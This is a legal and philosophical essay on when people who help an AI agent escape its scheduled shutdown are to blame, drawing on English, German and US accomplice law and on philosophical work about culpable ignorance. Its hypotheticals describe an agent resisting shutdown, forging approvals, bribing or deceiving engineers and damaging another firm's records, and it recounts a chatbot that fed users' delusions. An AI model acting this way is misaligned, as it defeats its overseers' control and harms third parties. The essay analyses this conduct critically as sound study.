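Capps replies that such examples show only that legislatures should define crimes by the wrong they mean to prevent. A law against battery ought to cover the person who punches someone, the person who builds a robot to do it and the person who trains a gorilla to do it, whatever the word "batter" ordinarily means. This is persuasive for battery but less so for promises. The engineer's case depends little on this dispute, because records can become corrupted without anyone corrupting them, as happens in a power cut, so a person can cause or contribute to the damage without doing it herself. Gardner's argument matters more if the charge is that somebody entered the firm's systems.

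A second defence is that the state needs derivative liability to deter people from helping criminals. Kaiserman agrees that deterrence is needed but answers that the state can punish helping directly.

English law can already hold a helper liable when no one else is guilty of the crime. Under sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, if she intends to assist it or believes that it will happen, whether or not it does. If the crime requires a guilty mind, section 47 requires the prosecution to prove that she believed the act would be done with that state of mind, that she was reckless about whether it would be, or that she would have had that state of mind herself if she had done the act.

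The last option suits an AI agent because it depends only on the helper's state of mind. It is less certain that the Act covers help given to something that is not a person. Section 44 does not say that the recipient of the help must be a person, but it refers to the commission of an offence, and a defendant could argue that only persons commit offences. The prosecution could reply that section 47 is concerned with the act, and that the helper's guilty mind makes up for the missing one. The prosecution's argument is probably stronger, because Parliament plainly meant to cover people who assist an innocent agent. But an innocent agent is still a human being, and the Act's wording leaves room for doubt.

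Even on the wide reading, the Act would not make the five engineers liable for the damage, because it requires that an engineer intended the damage or believed it would happen. Kaiserman's proposed offences could cover the paid, persuaded and threatened engineers if legislatures extended them to reckless contributions. They could cover the deceived engineer, who contributed just as much but was at most careless, only if carelessness were enough for the offence.

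### Wrongdoing without blame

One can also keep derivative liability and reject the second premise by allowing that a machine can do wrong without deserving blame. The case of the insane killer shows that this combination is at least coherent.

The philosopher Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares AI systems with organisations such as companies, which can also pursue goals and affect the world without being human. List distinguishes agents that merely have aims from moral agents, which can also recognise and respond to moral reasons. He argues tentatively that an AI system might qualify as a moral agent under certain conditions. An agent that had aims but no grasp of morality would be somewhat like the insane killer. It would have damaged the records on purpose, in some sense, so the engineer's guilt could derive from that act.

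In "Hard AI Crime" (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor describe machines as committing crimes. One of their examples is a trading program that manipulates a market on its own, despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it. They call such a crime "hard" because a court could not fairly punish anyone for it, human or artificial. They suggest deterring the program instead, since a system that factors penalties into its decisions may respond to them even if it cannot deserve them. Coco agrees that tracing a crime to a person can be difficult but rejects punishing AI, partly because a machine cannot suffer or feel guilt.

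The engineer's case is easier than the trading program's because a person did act wrongly, and the only doubt is what to call the wrong. The idea of a hard AI crime therefore applies less to her than to an agent that escapes its constraints without help.

Mukherjee and Chang more modestly propose that courts treat how an AI system operates as evidence about the people around it. Its pursuit of a goal stands in for intention, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for a standard of care. They call this a legal fiction and say explicitly that the machine has no guilt of its own. The law has used such fictions before. In ancient Rome, a slave could not be a party to a contract in his own right, but he could trade with a fund his master had set aside for him. The master was liable for the full debt if he had ordered the deal, and otherwise only up to the amount in the fund.

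In the engineer's case, a court could examine the agent's records. If a log that she could open listed "obtain the other firm's data" among the agent's next steps, that would be good evidence that she foresaw the damage or should have. It would not make her an accomplice, and Mukherjee and Chang do not suggest that it would. Their method helps to find out what people did and knew, which any of the other solutions would also need to establish.

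If one accepts that the agent can do wrong, the paid, persuaded and threatened engineers are accomplices to its evasion, because all three knew that it had no permission to keep running. The suspicious engineer may be one too, depending on how much awareness the law requires, but the deceived engineer is not. Even then, none of the five would be an accomplice to the damage, because accomplices must generally intend to assist the crime.

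This view also has a weakness. We can call an insane man's killing murder because humans can usually tell right from wrong and his illness explains why he could not. We may have no comparable basis for judging a program that never had that ability. Calling its behaviour wrong may then mean only that we had good reason to prevent it, which may well be true but gives weak grounds for finding anyone else guilty. Whether some future system could itself share the blame is a separate question.

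### Duties to the people a constraint protects

The solutions so far place the wrong in the damage or in the agent. A simpler possibility is that the engineer wronged someone by extending the access, whatever happened afterward. The limit was there for that person's benefit, and she owed it to them not to remove it.

Under German law, a prisoner who simply walks out commits no offence by escaping, which German lawyers usually explain by the natural human desire for freedom. But section 120 of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who frees a prisoner, persuades him to escape or helps him to do so. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or five for an official whose duty was to prevent the escape. The section also applies to helping people whom an authority has confined to an institution, who may be too ill to be guilty of anything. A legal system can therefore punish the helper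 while regarding the person who escapes as innocent, by making the help an offence in its own right. A court then does not need to establish that the helper assisted someone else's wrong.

The two maximum sentences suggest a way to compare people who help an AI system. The engineer and a stranger hired through RentAHuman may both do wrong if they knowingly help the agent stay running, but the engineer also betrays the trust that came with her credentials.

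The comparison with helping a prisoner escape is weakest on freedom. A prisoner has an interest in being free, and one can sympathise with the friend who smuggled in a file. Today's AI systems probably have no such interest, but this counts against the helper. If German law condemns someone for freeing a prisoner who has a serious interest in getting out, a person who frees a system with no such interest is hardly in a better position. Even if the persuaded engineer were right that the agent is suffering, that might justify breaking her duty, but it would not show that she had no duty.

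An animal is a better comparison for the damage. Suppose a zookeeper unlocks a tiger's cage and the tiger mauls a visitor. The tiger has done nothing wrong, and nobody would call the zookeeper its accomplice. She is to blame because she exposed people to the danger the cage was there to contain. Civil law is similar. As Mukherjee and Chang point out, the victim of an animal sues its owner or keeper, since an animal cannot be a defendant.

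An AI agent is less predictable than a tiger and, unlike a tiger, can forge an approval or offer money. These differences affect how much the engineer knew and why she acted, and so how much blame she deserves, but not whether she had a duty to the people the agent could harm.

Whether the duty covers the $1 million depends on what the shutdown was for. If the company scheduled it because the agent had been probing other firms' systems, the shutdown was meant to protect firms like the outside one, and the engineer wronged that firm by keeping the agent running. If the company only wanted to save on its electricity bill, she betrayed her employer's trust, but she did not wrong the outside firm merely by breaking the rule, because the shutdown was not meant to protect anyone else's records. She might still have been careless towards the outside firm if she saw signs of danger, as anyone might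 be who leaves a hazardous machine running.

This approach explains the cases of the paid, persuaded and threatened engineers better than the other approaches do, at least for the evasion itself. All three knowingly removed a limit without the authority to do so, and each can be at fault whatever the agent is, though the threatened engineer may have an excuse. The suspicious engineer risked doing the same, and the deceived engineer broke the rule without realising it. For the damage, the approach works best combined with the idea that helpers should answer for their own acts. Whom a helper could wrong then depends on the duty, and how badly she wrongs them depends on her state of mind.

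A moral duty, however, is not enough for criminal liability. German courts can punish the prisoner's friend only because the legislature wrote section 120. Krook proposes similar offences for people who knowingly and intentionally bypass an AI system's guardrails. Lawmakers would have to decide which guardrails deserve that protection. Usage caps probably do not, since a company can enforce caps itself by closing the user's account.

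## Deceived, or acting knowingly

The engineer has the same duty not to remove a limit whatever the agent is, but how badly she breaks it depends on what she knew. "Did she know?" sounds like a single question, and it is really four:

1. Did she know that a constraint existed?
2. Did she know that her act would help the AI system get past it?
3. Did she know that nobody entitled to lift the constraint had done so?
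4. Did she know what harm was likely?

The deceived engineer knew that extending the agent's access would keep it running past its scheduled shutdown. She wrongly believed that the extension was permitted, because the approval she had seen was forged. She had no special reason to expect harm, since she assumed that whoever approved the extension had considered the risks. That assumption would do little to excuse her if she had seen signs of danger herself, such as the agent probing another firm's servers, because even a genuine approval would not make it safe to leave the agent running.

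A deceiver can mislead someone about any of the four. A hired worker who carries a parcel to a data centre may not know that an AI system is involved, or that anyone has set limits on it. An engineer may believe that the command she is entering only archives old files. Another may know that nobody has approved the extension, but believe the agent when it says it needs two more days to finish the payroll. She knowingly helps with the evasion and is deceived only about the damage. Her situation is probably common, since anyone who wants help has a reason to play down the risk.

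### Essential matters

English criminal courts ask much the same questions about an accomplice. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), Lord Goddard, then Lord Chief Justice, said that a person can aid and abet an offence only if he knows "the essential matters which constitute that offence". He does not have to know that those matters amount to an offence, because ignorance of the law is not a defence. A court may infer that he knew the facts if he deliberately ignored the obvious, which is a greater risk for the suspicious engineer than for the deceived one.

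Which matters are essential depends on the offence. Suppose a statute made it a crime to keep an AI system running past a compulsory shutdown without authority. The shutdown, the effect of the extension and the lack of authority would all be essential. The deceived engineer would not be an accomplice, because she did not know that authority was lacking. The paid engineer would be an accomplice even if she had never heard of the statute. The damage to the outside firm would not be essential to this offence. If the charge were helping to damage the firm's records, the damage would be essential and the missing approval might hardly matter.

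Commercial Motor reported a case in 1963 that resembles the engineer's, because it also involved a missing permission. A company had hired a haulier without asking whether it held the proper licences. One of the haulier's vehicles was not properly licensed, and the prosecution accused the company of aiding and abetting the offence, while conceding that the company had not known. The company was not an abettor, because although it may have been careless not to ask, being careless about an essential matter is not the same as knowing about it.

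A mistake about permission can be hard to classify as a mistake of fact or a mistake about a rule. The engineer might have a genuine email from her team leader approving the extension when, under company policy, only a safety committee can approve one. She has every relevant document but has misunderstood who may decide. Strictly speaking, Lord Goddard's rule about ignorance of the law should not count against her, because a company policy is not the criminal law. She mistakenly believes that the company has consented, so she is in nearly the same position as someone who was given a forged approval.

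The timing of the knowledge also matters. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1958), Mr Justice Slade said the prosecution must prove that the defendant knew the essential matters and helped "with such knowledge". An engineer who discovers the forgery an hour after entering the command did not have that knowledge when she helped, though what she does after discovering it has to be judged separately.

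### When a deceived person is an innocent agent

A deceived adult can be an innocent agent, just as a small child can. Krook illustrates this with *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she unknowingly handed it to their child, who died. The husband, but not the wife, was guilty of murder.

The best-known modern case is *Cogan and Leak* (1975). Leak got his friend Cogan to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Cogan said he had believed she did. According to Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak*, she sobbed throughout, and Cogan was convicted because his belief was unreasonable. But in April 1975 the House of Lords decided in *Morgan* that a man who really believed the woman consented was not guilty of rape, even if his belief was unreasonable. The Court of Appeal applied that decision and cleared Cogan.

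The court upheld Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting rape. A rape had taken place despite the acquittal of his friend Cogan, because Leak's wife had not consented and Leak knew it. The judges thought Cogan's lack of a guilty intention irrelevant, since Leak "was using him as a means to procure a criminal purpose". ICLR's *R v Cogan*, the entry kept by the publisher of the official law reports, accordingly describes Cogan as innocent of the offence and raises the question of whether Leak committed one.

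Cogan was convicted at trial and cleared on appeal, while Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting was upheld. Krook writes, inaccurately, that Cogan was not charged and that the court found Leak guilty as the principal. The error matters because the court accepted that one man could be guilty of assisting a rape while the man he assisted was guilty of nothing, which is hard to reconcile with a strict view of derivative liability.

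If a colleague forged the approval to keep his favourite project running, he is in Leak's position and the deceived engineer is his innocent agent. If the AI agent forged it, nobody is in Leak's position, unless some person set it up to deceive her. She is innocent either way because she lacked the necessary knowledge, and she does not need to show that a guilty person tricked her.

Whether someone is an innocent agent depends on which wrong is in question. The engineer who was told about the payroll may be innocent of the damage but not of the evasion. In one of Krook's scenarios, an AI agent helps a user rob a bank by hiring one person to rent a van and another to give firearms training. The person who rents the van is innocent of the robbery if they know only about the van. A trainer who has learned from the agent that "their human" wants to rob a bank is not innocent of it, even if the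 training itself is legal.

A person can also be legally innocent and still be to blame. Few people would call Cogan blameless, and English law has since abolished the rule that cleared him, according to commentary listed in vLex's *R v Cogan*. His belief may have been sincere, but the evidence against it was in front of him. The deceived engineer could be at fault in the same way, for example if the forged approval misspelt the director's name and one phone call would have exposed the forgery.

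### Whether anyone is to blame for not knowing

Most people would blame her for not making that call. Two philosophers, Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, have argued that such blame is much harder to justify than it seems. Zimmerman (1997), in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance*, describes a man called Perry who tries to save a woman called Doris from a wrecked car and accidentally injures her. If Perry did not realise that moving her was dangerous, it seems unfair to blame him unless he was at fault for not realising it. The argument generalises this thought:

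1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. People cannot choose their beliefs at will. So she is to blame for her ignorance only if it resulted from something she did or failed to do earlier, such as not reading a manual.
3. She is to blame for that earlier failure only if she knew at the time that she was doing wrong, or was to blame for not knowing it.
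4. If she did not know, the same reasoning applies to that ignorance, and so on back.
5. The regress can stop only at a point where she did wrong knowingly. If there is no such point, she is not to blame at all.

Philosophers call the knowing wrong at the end of the chain akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. The engineer did not phone the director because it never occurred to her that the approval might be forged. It never occurred to her because she had missed a training session on forgeries, and she had missed the session because she thought it would repeat the previous year's. On this argument, she is blameless because she never did anything she believed to be wrong. If she had skipped the session to go shopping, knowing that she ought to attend, she would be to blame for skipping it and therefore for accepting the forged approval.

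Zimmerman thinks that ignorance seldom has this sort of history, so people are to blame for far less than we suppose. He calls the view "pretty radical" in a quotation from a review of one of his later books, excerpted in Philosophy News. Rosen went further in 2004. He thought we could never be confident that anybody had acted against her better judgement, because other people's minds are so hard to read and our own are not much easier. He concluded that we should suspend judgement about blame in every case.

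Rosen's sceptical addition is the weakest part of his argument. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, points out that people often know they are acting against their better judgement, and sometimes admit it, as when they take a third helping of ice cream despite their cholesterol. He also imagines a doctor who knows that she tends to forget to check charts but never asks anyone to back her up, because asking would be embarrassing. When she gives a patient the wrong blood, her culpability can be traced to her knowing failure to ask for help. The same would apply to an engineer who put off checking approvals for a similar reason.

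The rest of the argument is harder to dismiss. Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, extends it from factual to moral ignorance. A factually ignorant person does not know what she is doing or what will result, while a morally ignorant person knows both but does not see that the act is wrong. Rosen discusses an ancient slaveholder who knows exactly how his slaves live but has never met anyone who thinks slavery is wrong. He has thought about morality as much as most people do, and he has never heard an argument against slavery. On Rosen's view, he is not to blame for keeping slaves.

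### Two replies to the regress

FitzPatrick accepts that moral ignorance can excuse, but thinks people can be to blame for their ignorance even when it doesn't result from knowing wrongdoing. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless banker in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*. Potter thinks his treatment of poor families is acceptable business, and he may never have gone against his own conscience. But he has lived for years among people who disagree, he is capable of understanding them, and he has dismissed their objections out of arrogance and laziness. FitzPatrick argues that if Potter could reasonably have been expected to listen, and failed to because he indulged such vices, he is to blame for his ignorance.

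According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Neil Levy objects that this expectation is unfair because Potter thinks his critics are fools, and so has no reason he could recognise for taking them seriously. That would be a good objection if Potter did not know that relying on one's own circle is a bad way to find things out. But as FitzPatrick describes him, he knows this from business, where he would never trust a single firm of analysts with an interest in the answer. He already has the reason and has failed to apply it to his morals, which makes it fairer to expect better of him.

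FitzPatrick holds that some people who reach the wrong moral answer are not to blame. A person may have grown up under such thorough indoctrination that nobody could expect her to see through it. Some moral questions are so hard that careful people get them wrong, and some depend on facts that are difficult to establish. FitzPatrick admits that he has no clear rule for deciding which cases qualify.

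Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, thinks many businesspeople have thought seriously about their methods and argued about them with critics, but still reached the wrong conclusion. If blame required laziness or arrogance in forming one's beliefs, these people would all escape it. Harman would blame them anyway, because she thinks false moral beliefs do not generally excuse wrongdoing.

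Her argument starts from a case of factual ignorance in which Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, thinking through no fault of her own that it is sugar. Everyone agrees that she is blameless. Rosen concluded that ignorance excuses, but Harman concludes only that Anne is blameless because nothing she knew would make her act blameworthy. Anne did not know that she was poisoning anyone or even risking it. The slaveholder knows that he is enslaving people, and Harman thinks this knowledge is enough for blame, whatever he thinks of slavery. One explanation she offers is that people are blameworthy when they act from caring too little about what matters morally. Talbert (2013), in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*, similarly holds that a person's act can express contempt for others even if his moral ignorance is not his fault.

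Harman also distinguishes not knowing something from believing something false. In her variant of the coffee case, Alice thinks the spoon is equally likely to hold sugar or cyanide, and she stirs it in anyway. She does not know that she is poisoning Bob, but no one would accept that as an excuse. Similarly, Harman says that a person who is unsure whether an act is wrong can be blameworthy for doing it if she has an alternative she is sure is permissible.

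Harman accepts that, on her view, people can be blameworthy for beliefs they formed responsibly, because they had the bad luck to live in circumstances that made them worse people. FitzPatrick later objected that nobody deserves blame unless we could reasonably have expected better of them. Mason (2015) suggests a compromise with two kinds of blameworthiness. The ordinary kind requires that the person knew she was doing wrong. The other applies to people who did not know, if their ignorance shows bad will, although an unfortunate upbringing can make them less blameworthy.

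### A helper who sees nothing wrong

None of the five engineers fits this debate exactly, so suppose there is a sixth. Nobody has deceived, threatened or paid her. She knows that the agent is due to shut down, that extending its access will keep it running, that nobody has approved the extension, and that it may damage other firms' data. She also knows that the agent feels nothing. She extends the access with a clear conscience because she thinks shutdown schedules are needless fuss and companies with weak security get what they deserve.

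*Johnson v Youden* does not help her, since she knows the facts and is at most ignorant of a rule. But Zimmerman and Rosen would have to hold her morally blameless unless she had knowingly done wrong earlier, for example by refusing to read a report about a previous accident because she suspected it would change her mind. Without such a fault, their view makes her as blameless as the engineer who missed the training session, which is very hard to believe of someone who knowingly risked a stranger's property.

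FitzPatrick would consider the engineer's surroundings. She works with people who worry about these risks and talk about them at lunch, and she would be furious if her own bank ignored its access rules. She can reasonably be expected to see that the outside firm might feel the same, and she is to blame if she dismissed the thought out of contempt for cautious colleagues. For Harman, it is enough that she knew she was exposing other people to a serious loss for no good reason, and went ahead because she cared too little about their loss.

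Harman's explanation seems to deserve more weight when we assess responsibility for the damage. The outside firm's complaint is about how the engineer treated it, and that complaint would stand even if she had studied ethics at length and misunderstood it. FitzPatrick's explanation is more useful for the evasion itself, because people can reasonably disagree about how much some constraints matter. An engineer may think carefully and conclude that nobody is wronged if a harmless research agent runs an hour over its schedule. If she is mistaken, a conscientious person could make the same mistake, and it would be harsh to say that it shows contempt for anyone.

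The two replies agree about moral errors that come from factual ones. FitzPatrick allows blameless disagreement where the facts are hard to discern. Harman says that when a blameless factual mistake leads a person to a false moral belief, that belief does not show that she cares too little. A helper who thinks she must free an AI system because it is suffering may be right to care about suffering but wrong that the system is suffering.

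### James and the $900 computer

The best real test of this is the case of James, who set out to free ChatGPT. KIOS's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes his case in detail. James had used ChatGPT since about the time it came out, at first much as he used Google. Then he began discussing philosophy with it, and the conversations became a creative and "quasi-spiritual" project. At some point he came to believe that the chatbot was alive, and from then on he thought he had to get it out.

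He kept the $900 project secret from OpenAI because, he said, "if they found out, they could shut it down". His friends knew he was excited about something to do with AI but didn't know how far it had gone.

In the summer of 2025, *The New York Times* published an article about Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto. Brooks had asked ChatGPT a question about pi, and over weeks of conversation it told him that he was inventing a new kind of mathematics. He came to believe that this mathematics had made the chatbot sentient and let it operate outside its rules. James was still planning his rescue when he read the article, and he recognised himself within a few paragraphs. He sent it to his friends, who wrote back to say how sorry they were. Soon afterwards he contacted the Human Line, a support group of around 200 members that Brooks had helped to found. Both men now moderate it.

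James does well on some of the four questions and badly on others. He knew that OpenAI controlled ChatGPT and could shut down what he was doing, and he kept it secret because he knew he had no permission. He was wrong to think that his computer would free the chatbot, and wrong about what the chatbot was. He may not have thought about harm to other people at all. He seems to have thought the main danger was to the chatbot.

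His true beliefs make him answerable for deliberately trying to take a system out of the control of the company entitled to run it, and for hiding the attempt so that the company could not stop him. Unlike the deceived engineer, he cannot say that he thought he had approval. If the plan had somehow worked, OpenAI could fairly have said that he knew whose system it was and knew the company would have refused if he had asked.

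How far a person's false beliefs excuse him depends on what would have been permissible if they had been true. Suppose a man smashes a car window on a hot day to rescue a baby, and the baby turns out to be a doll. He knew he was breaking somebody else's window. But breaking it would have been right if the baby had been real, so we excuse him, provided his mistake was understandable. We would not excuse him for then driving off in the car, because a real baby would not have justified that.

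In the same way, if ChatGPT had been a captive person, the secrecy and the $900 might have been no more than a rescue required. Whether a real captive would justify such a rescue needs a separate argument. But even a sincere belief that the system was a captive would not excuse a rescuer who ignored what it might do to other people once freed, since a suffering being can also be dangerous. As far as anyone has reported, James put no one else in danger, so he has little to excuse beyond deceiving the company and trying to take its system.

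The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a fictional rescuer who is almost James's opposite. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes it is wrong to "steal" him. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is responding to Jim's humanity, even if he could not put it that way. Zimmerman thinks Huck is to blame because he does what he believes is wrong. Huck helped a real person despite his false moral beliefs. James's belief that one should not leave a sentient being in captivity was decent enough, but he was almost certainly wrong that there was such a being. If motive is what counts, both should be judged favorably, but James still needs an excuse, while Huck does not because he did the right thing.

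The next question is whether James's mistake was his own fault. Zimmerman and Rosen would look for a moment when he knew he ought to check and chose not to, and nothing in his account suggests one. FitzPatrick would ask what we could have expected of him. James could have shown the conversations to his friends. One newspaper article quickly changed his mind, which suggests that an outside view might have worked earlier. But his false belief came mainly from a system that kept agreeing with him for hours at a time. James called it "a frictionless environment". It seems fair to blame him a little for telling nobody. Whether a delusion excuses people in its own right, by damaging their ability to check, is a further question.

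### Telling deception from pretence

James's account of himself is easy to believe, but others will have stronger reasons to lie. After the outside firm has lost $1 million, the paid engineer would benefit from saying she thought the extension was approved. FitzPatrick remarks that people who knew better often prefer to say afterwards that they were confused, because confusion is less embarrassing than bad values. Since nobody can inspect what a helper believed at the time, we have to judge her by what she did.

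Secrecy is usually the most telling sign of what a person knew. FitzPatrick argues that hiding an act is good evidence that the person knew others would think it wrong. It does not prove that she thought so too. He mentions Eric Poehlman, a University of Vermont scientist who falsified data and later told a court that doing so had come to seem right because people in his lab depended on him for their salaries. If that was true, he hid the falsification only because others would have stopped him. James's secrecy similarly shows that he knew OpenAI would object, but it is consistent with a sincere belief that he was saving somebody.

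Secrecy is much more damaging for an engineer who says she saw an approval. A person who thinks she has permission normally has no reason to delete the record of using it. She might have an innocent explanation if whoever forged the approval also told her to keep the matter confidential, as a clever forger would. That would explain saying nothing to the rest of the office, but not hiding the extension from the director who had supposedly signed it.

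Questions are useful evidence because deceived people often ask them and receive false answers. Brooks asked ChatGPT how someone who had not finished high school could be making mathematical discoveries, and it told him that this gave him a unique perspective. If an engineer wrote to ask why the shutdown had moved and got a plausible reply, that record is hard to explain if she already knew the truth. Silence is weaker evidence, because an engineer who asked nothing may have trusted the approval or may have preferred not to find out. The company that hired the unlicensed haulier made no inquiries and still did not know that the haulier had no licence. Some questions count against the person who asks them, such as whether anyone will be able to tell who entered the command.

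Conduct after learning the truth is often the best evidence of whether someone was deceived, especially if it comes before anyone has been caught. Regret that begins only at a disciplinary hearing is much weaker evidence. Brooks had been warning government authorities in the United States and Canada about dangers that did not exist, which he would have been unlikely to do if he had known the claims were false. When his doubts grew, he took the claims to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, and then confronted ChatGPT. James told his friends as soon as he understood, though no one had accused him of anything.

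What the deceived engineer does over the two days is evidence of what she believed. If she discovers the forgery on the first evening, revokes the extension and tells the company, there seems little reason to doubt that the forgery fooled her. If she discovers it and says nothing, she may still have been deceived when she entered the command. But from that evening on she knows that nobody approved the extension, so the forgery no longer excuses her for leaving the agent running.

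## How much awareness is enough: purpose, knowledge, suspicion and wilful ignorance

The paid engineer can't point to a forgery, because she knew that nobody had approved the extension. Her defence is that she wanted the money and never cared whether the agent kept running. She would have been just as content if it had crashed a minute later. The suspicious engineer can say that she didn't know, although she suspected and did not look. The paid engineer's defence works only if blame requires more than knowledge, while the suspicious engineer's works only if blame requires at least knowledge.

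### Counterfeit notes and stolen silver

In the 1930s a man called Peoni sold counterfeit banknotes to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey. Police arrested Dorsey when he tried to spend them in Brooklyn, and a trial court convicted Peoni as an accomplice to Dorsey's possession of the notes. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Judge Learned Hand reversed the conviction because Regno could do what he liked with the notes after buying them, and Peoni had no stake in whether Dorsey got any. Hand wrote that an accomplice must take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

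Two years later, in 1940, another federal appeals court disagreed. According to Quimbee's *Backun v. United States*, Backun sold stolen silverware to a man called Zucker, who was to take it south and sell it to pawnshops. Judge John Parker held that a seller who knows what serious crime the buyer has in mind can be an accomplice, because he could have refused to sell. Parker gave the example of a man who sells a gun knowing that the buyer means to commit murder. Having charged the full price would hardly be a defence. Backun seems to have wanted Zucker to carry the silver south, so Hand might well have convicted him too, even under his own rule.

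American courts have wavered on whether knowingly helping with a crime is enough to make someone an accomplice. Girgis (2013), in *The Mens Rea of Accomplice Liability*, quotes a tally of federal rulings that shows even the Supreme Court changing its position. The Court accepted knowledge as enough in 1870, seemed to accept it in 1947, rejected it in 1949, and in 1961 accepted it where the help was substantial.

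Girgis argues against a knowledge standard with the example of Cassius, a cashier who sells Brutus a hammer. Cassius has reason to believe that Brutus will use it to break into Caesar's palace, and makes the sale only to please his supervisor. Girgis thinks Cassius may be morally to blame, and might even deserve conviction for some lesser offence, but not for the break-in. Someone who intends an outcome is ready to promote it and to change his methods if they fail, but if Brutus had dropped the hammer in the river, Cassius would not have brought him another. There is also a practical worry that a rule making every knowing seller an accomplice would force shopkeepers to police their customers.

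The case for treating knowledge as enough seems stronger from Caesar's point of view. He has a complaint against Cassius, who could have spared him a burglary with no worse consequence than an irritated supervisor. Cassius can't answer that complaint by saying he didn't care either way, because his indifference is a large part of what Caesar would hold against him.

Some courts have taken a middle position by looking at what the helper supplied. In 1940 the US Supreme Court cleared sellers of sugar and yeast whose customers were making illegal spirits. But in 1943 it upheld the conviction of Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company that had sold large quantities of morphine to a doctor who supplied addicts. When the authorities suggested that the company drop its bulk discounts, it did so but built the discount into its ordinary price. These were conspiracy cases, but the difference between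 sugar and morphine matters for helpers generally. Anyone may buy sugar, while the law restricts morphine because of what people do with it. An engineer's credentials are much more like morphine, since her company gives them to a few people, for limited uses, because of the damage that other uses could do.

The seriousness of the crime can also matter. Girgis cites *People v. Lauria*, a 1967 California case about the owner of a telephone answering service. The court suggested that knowledge alone might be enough to convict such an owner if his customers were using the service to collect ransoms or distribute heroin.

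### The indifferent helper

The US Supreme Court's *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) brought the two standards closer together. Justus Rosemond and two companions met a buyer to sell him a pound of marijuana. The buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs, and one of the three fired at him, though witnesses disagreed about which one. A federal statute adds years to the sentence of anyone who uses a gun in a drug deal, and the prosecution argued that even if Rosemond had not fired, he had helped whoever did. Rosemond replied that he could not be an accomplice to an armed deal unless he had wanted a gun there.

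The Court rejected this. It held that someone who actively takes part in a crime, knowing its full extent and character, intends that crime, whether he joins in "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding". But he must have learned of the gun early enough to do something about it, such as walk away. The trial judge had not told the jury this, so the Court set the judgment aside and sent the case back.

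In a footnote, the Court left open the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal, knowing but not caring how he will use the weapon. The paid engineer also knows and doesn't care, but she differs from the shop owner because she carries out the step that takes the agent past its limit, using access that few people have. A company that rents out computing power at its usual price, and learns that one customer is keeping an agent running after it was meant to be shut down, is closer to the gun shop.

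The engineer's indifference is also narrower than it sounds. If her payment depends on the agent still running the next morning, she wants it to keep running. If she gets a flat fee for entering the command, she still intends to extend the agent's access, since that is what she is selling, and is indifferent only to what happens afterwards. Girgis's own proposal would give this difference more weight. He would count a helper as an accomplice if she intends the principal to form or keep a plan to commit the crime, and neither intends nor expects the plan to fail. The engineer on a flat fee may not care whether the agent keeps its plan, supposing it has one, so she might not count as an accomplice on this test, though it would be odd if her guilt depended on how she was paid.

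English law applies more directly to the paid engineer. An accessory must intend to assist and know the essential matters of the offence, but need not want the crime to happen. The UK Supreme Court's decision in *R v Jogee* (2016) gives an arms supplier as a possible example. In *National Coal Board v Gamble*, Mr Justice Devlin had made much the same point about a man who sells a gun to be used in a murder and cares only about his profit.

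Purpose is a poor guide to moral blame. Of the five engineers, the persuaded engineer most clearly shares the agent's aim, because she thinks it is suffering and wants it to survive. Hand's test would make her the plainest accomplice and leave some doubt about the paid engineer, though most people would think better of her than of him. A helper's purpose makes her more blameworthy only if it was bad, such as wanting the outside firm ruined. Knowing that she was helping the agent evade its constraints seems enough to make her blameworthy for the evasion itself. Courts have better reason to hesitate before treating knowledge as enough, because they convict an accomplice of the whole crime. A lesser offence for knowing helpers, such as criminal facilitation in New York, avoids the choice between convicting them of the whole crime and acquitting them.

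### Foreseeing something worse

An engineer who knowingly helps with the evasion may also foresee that the agent could do damage. For thirty years, English law treated such foresight harshly. In *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen* (1985), the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held that if two people set out to commit one crime and one of them committed another, the other person was also guilty of the second crime if he had foreseen that it might happen.

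In *Jogee*, the UK Supreme Court held that the law had taken a wrong turn in 1985 by treating foresight as a substitute for intention. Ameen Jogee had been egging on a friend, who stabbed a man to death in Leicester. The court held that an accessory must intend to assist the further crime, though a jury may infer that intention from foresight. The judges went back to older cases, including one from 1831 in which two men went out by night to steal apples. When a watchman caught them, one of the thieves beat him with a bludgeon. The judge told the jury that the other thief was guilty of the attack only if the pair had set out with the shared purpose of using extreme violence on anyone who tried to stop them.

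Krook still cites *Chan Wing-siu* for the rule that a user who sets an AI agent to commit one crime is also liable for a more serious one that he foresaw as possible. English law dropped that test in *Jogee* in February 2016, although Australia's High Court declined to follow *Jogee* later that year. The difference matters for anyone who helps an AI system, because almost everybody can now foresee that an agent outside its limits might do something worse. If foresight were enough, a person who helped with a minor breach could be guilty of nearly anything that followed.

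Not knowing the details does not by itself excuse a helper. *Jogee* approves the conviction of a man called Maxwell, who guided a car full of terrorists to a country inn in Northern Ireland. He knew that they meant to attack it but not whether they would shoot, bomb or burn. It was enough that the attack fell within the range of crimes he meant to assist. Similarly, an engineer who knows that an agent would use two more days to take something from another firm is not excused because she didn't know which files it would take.

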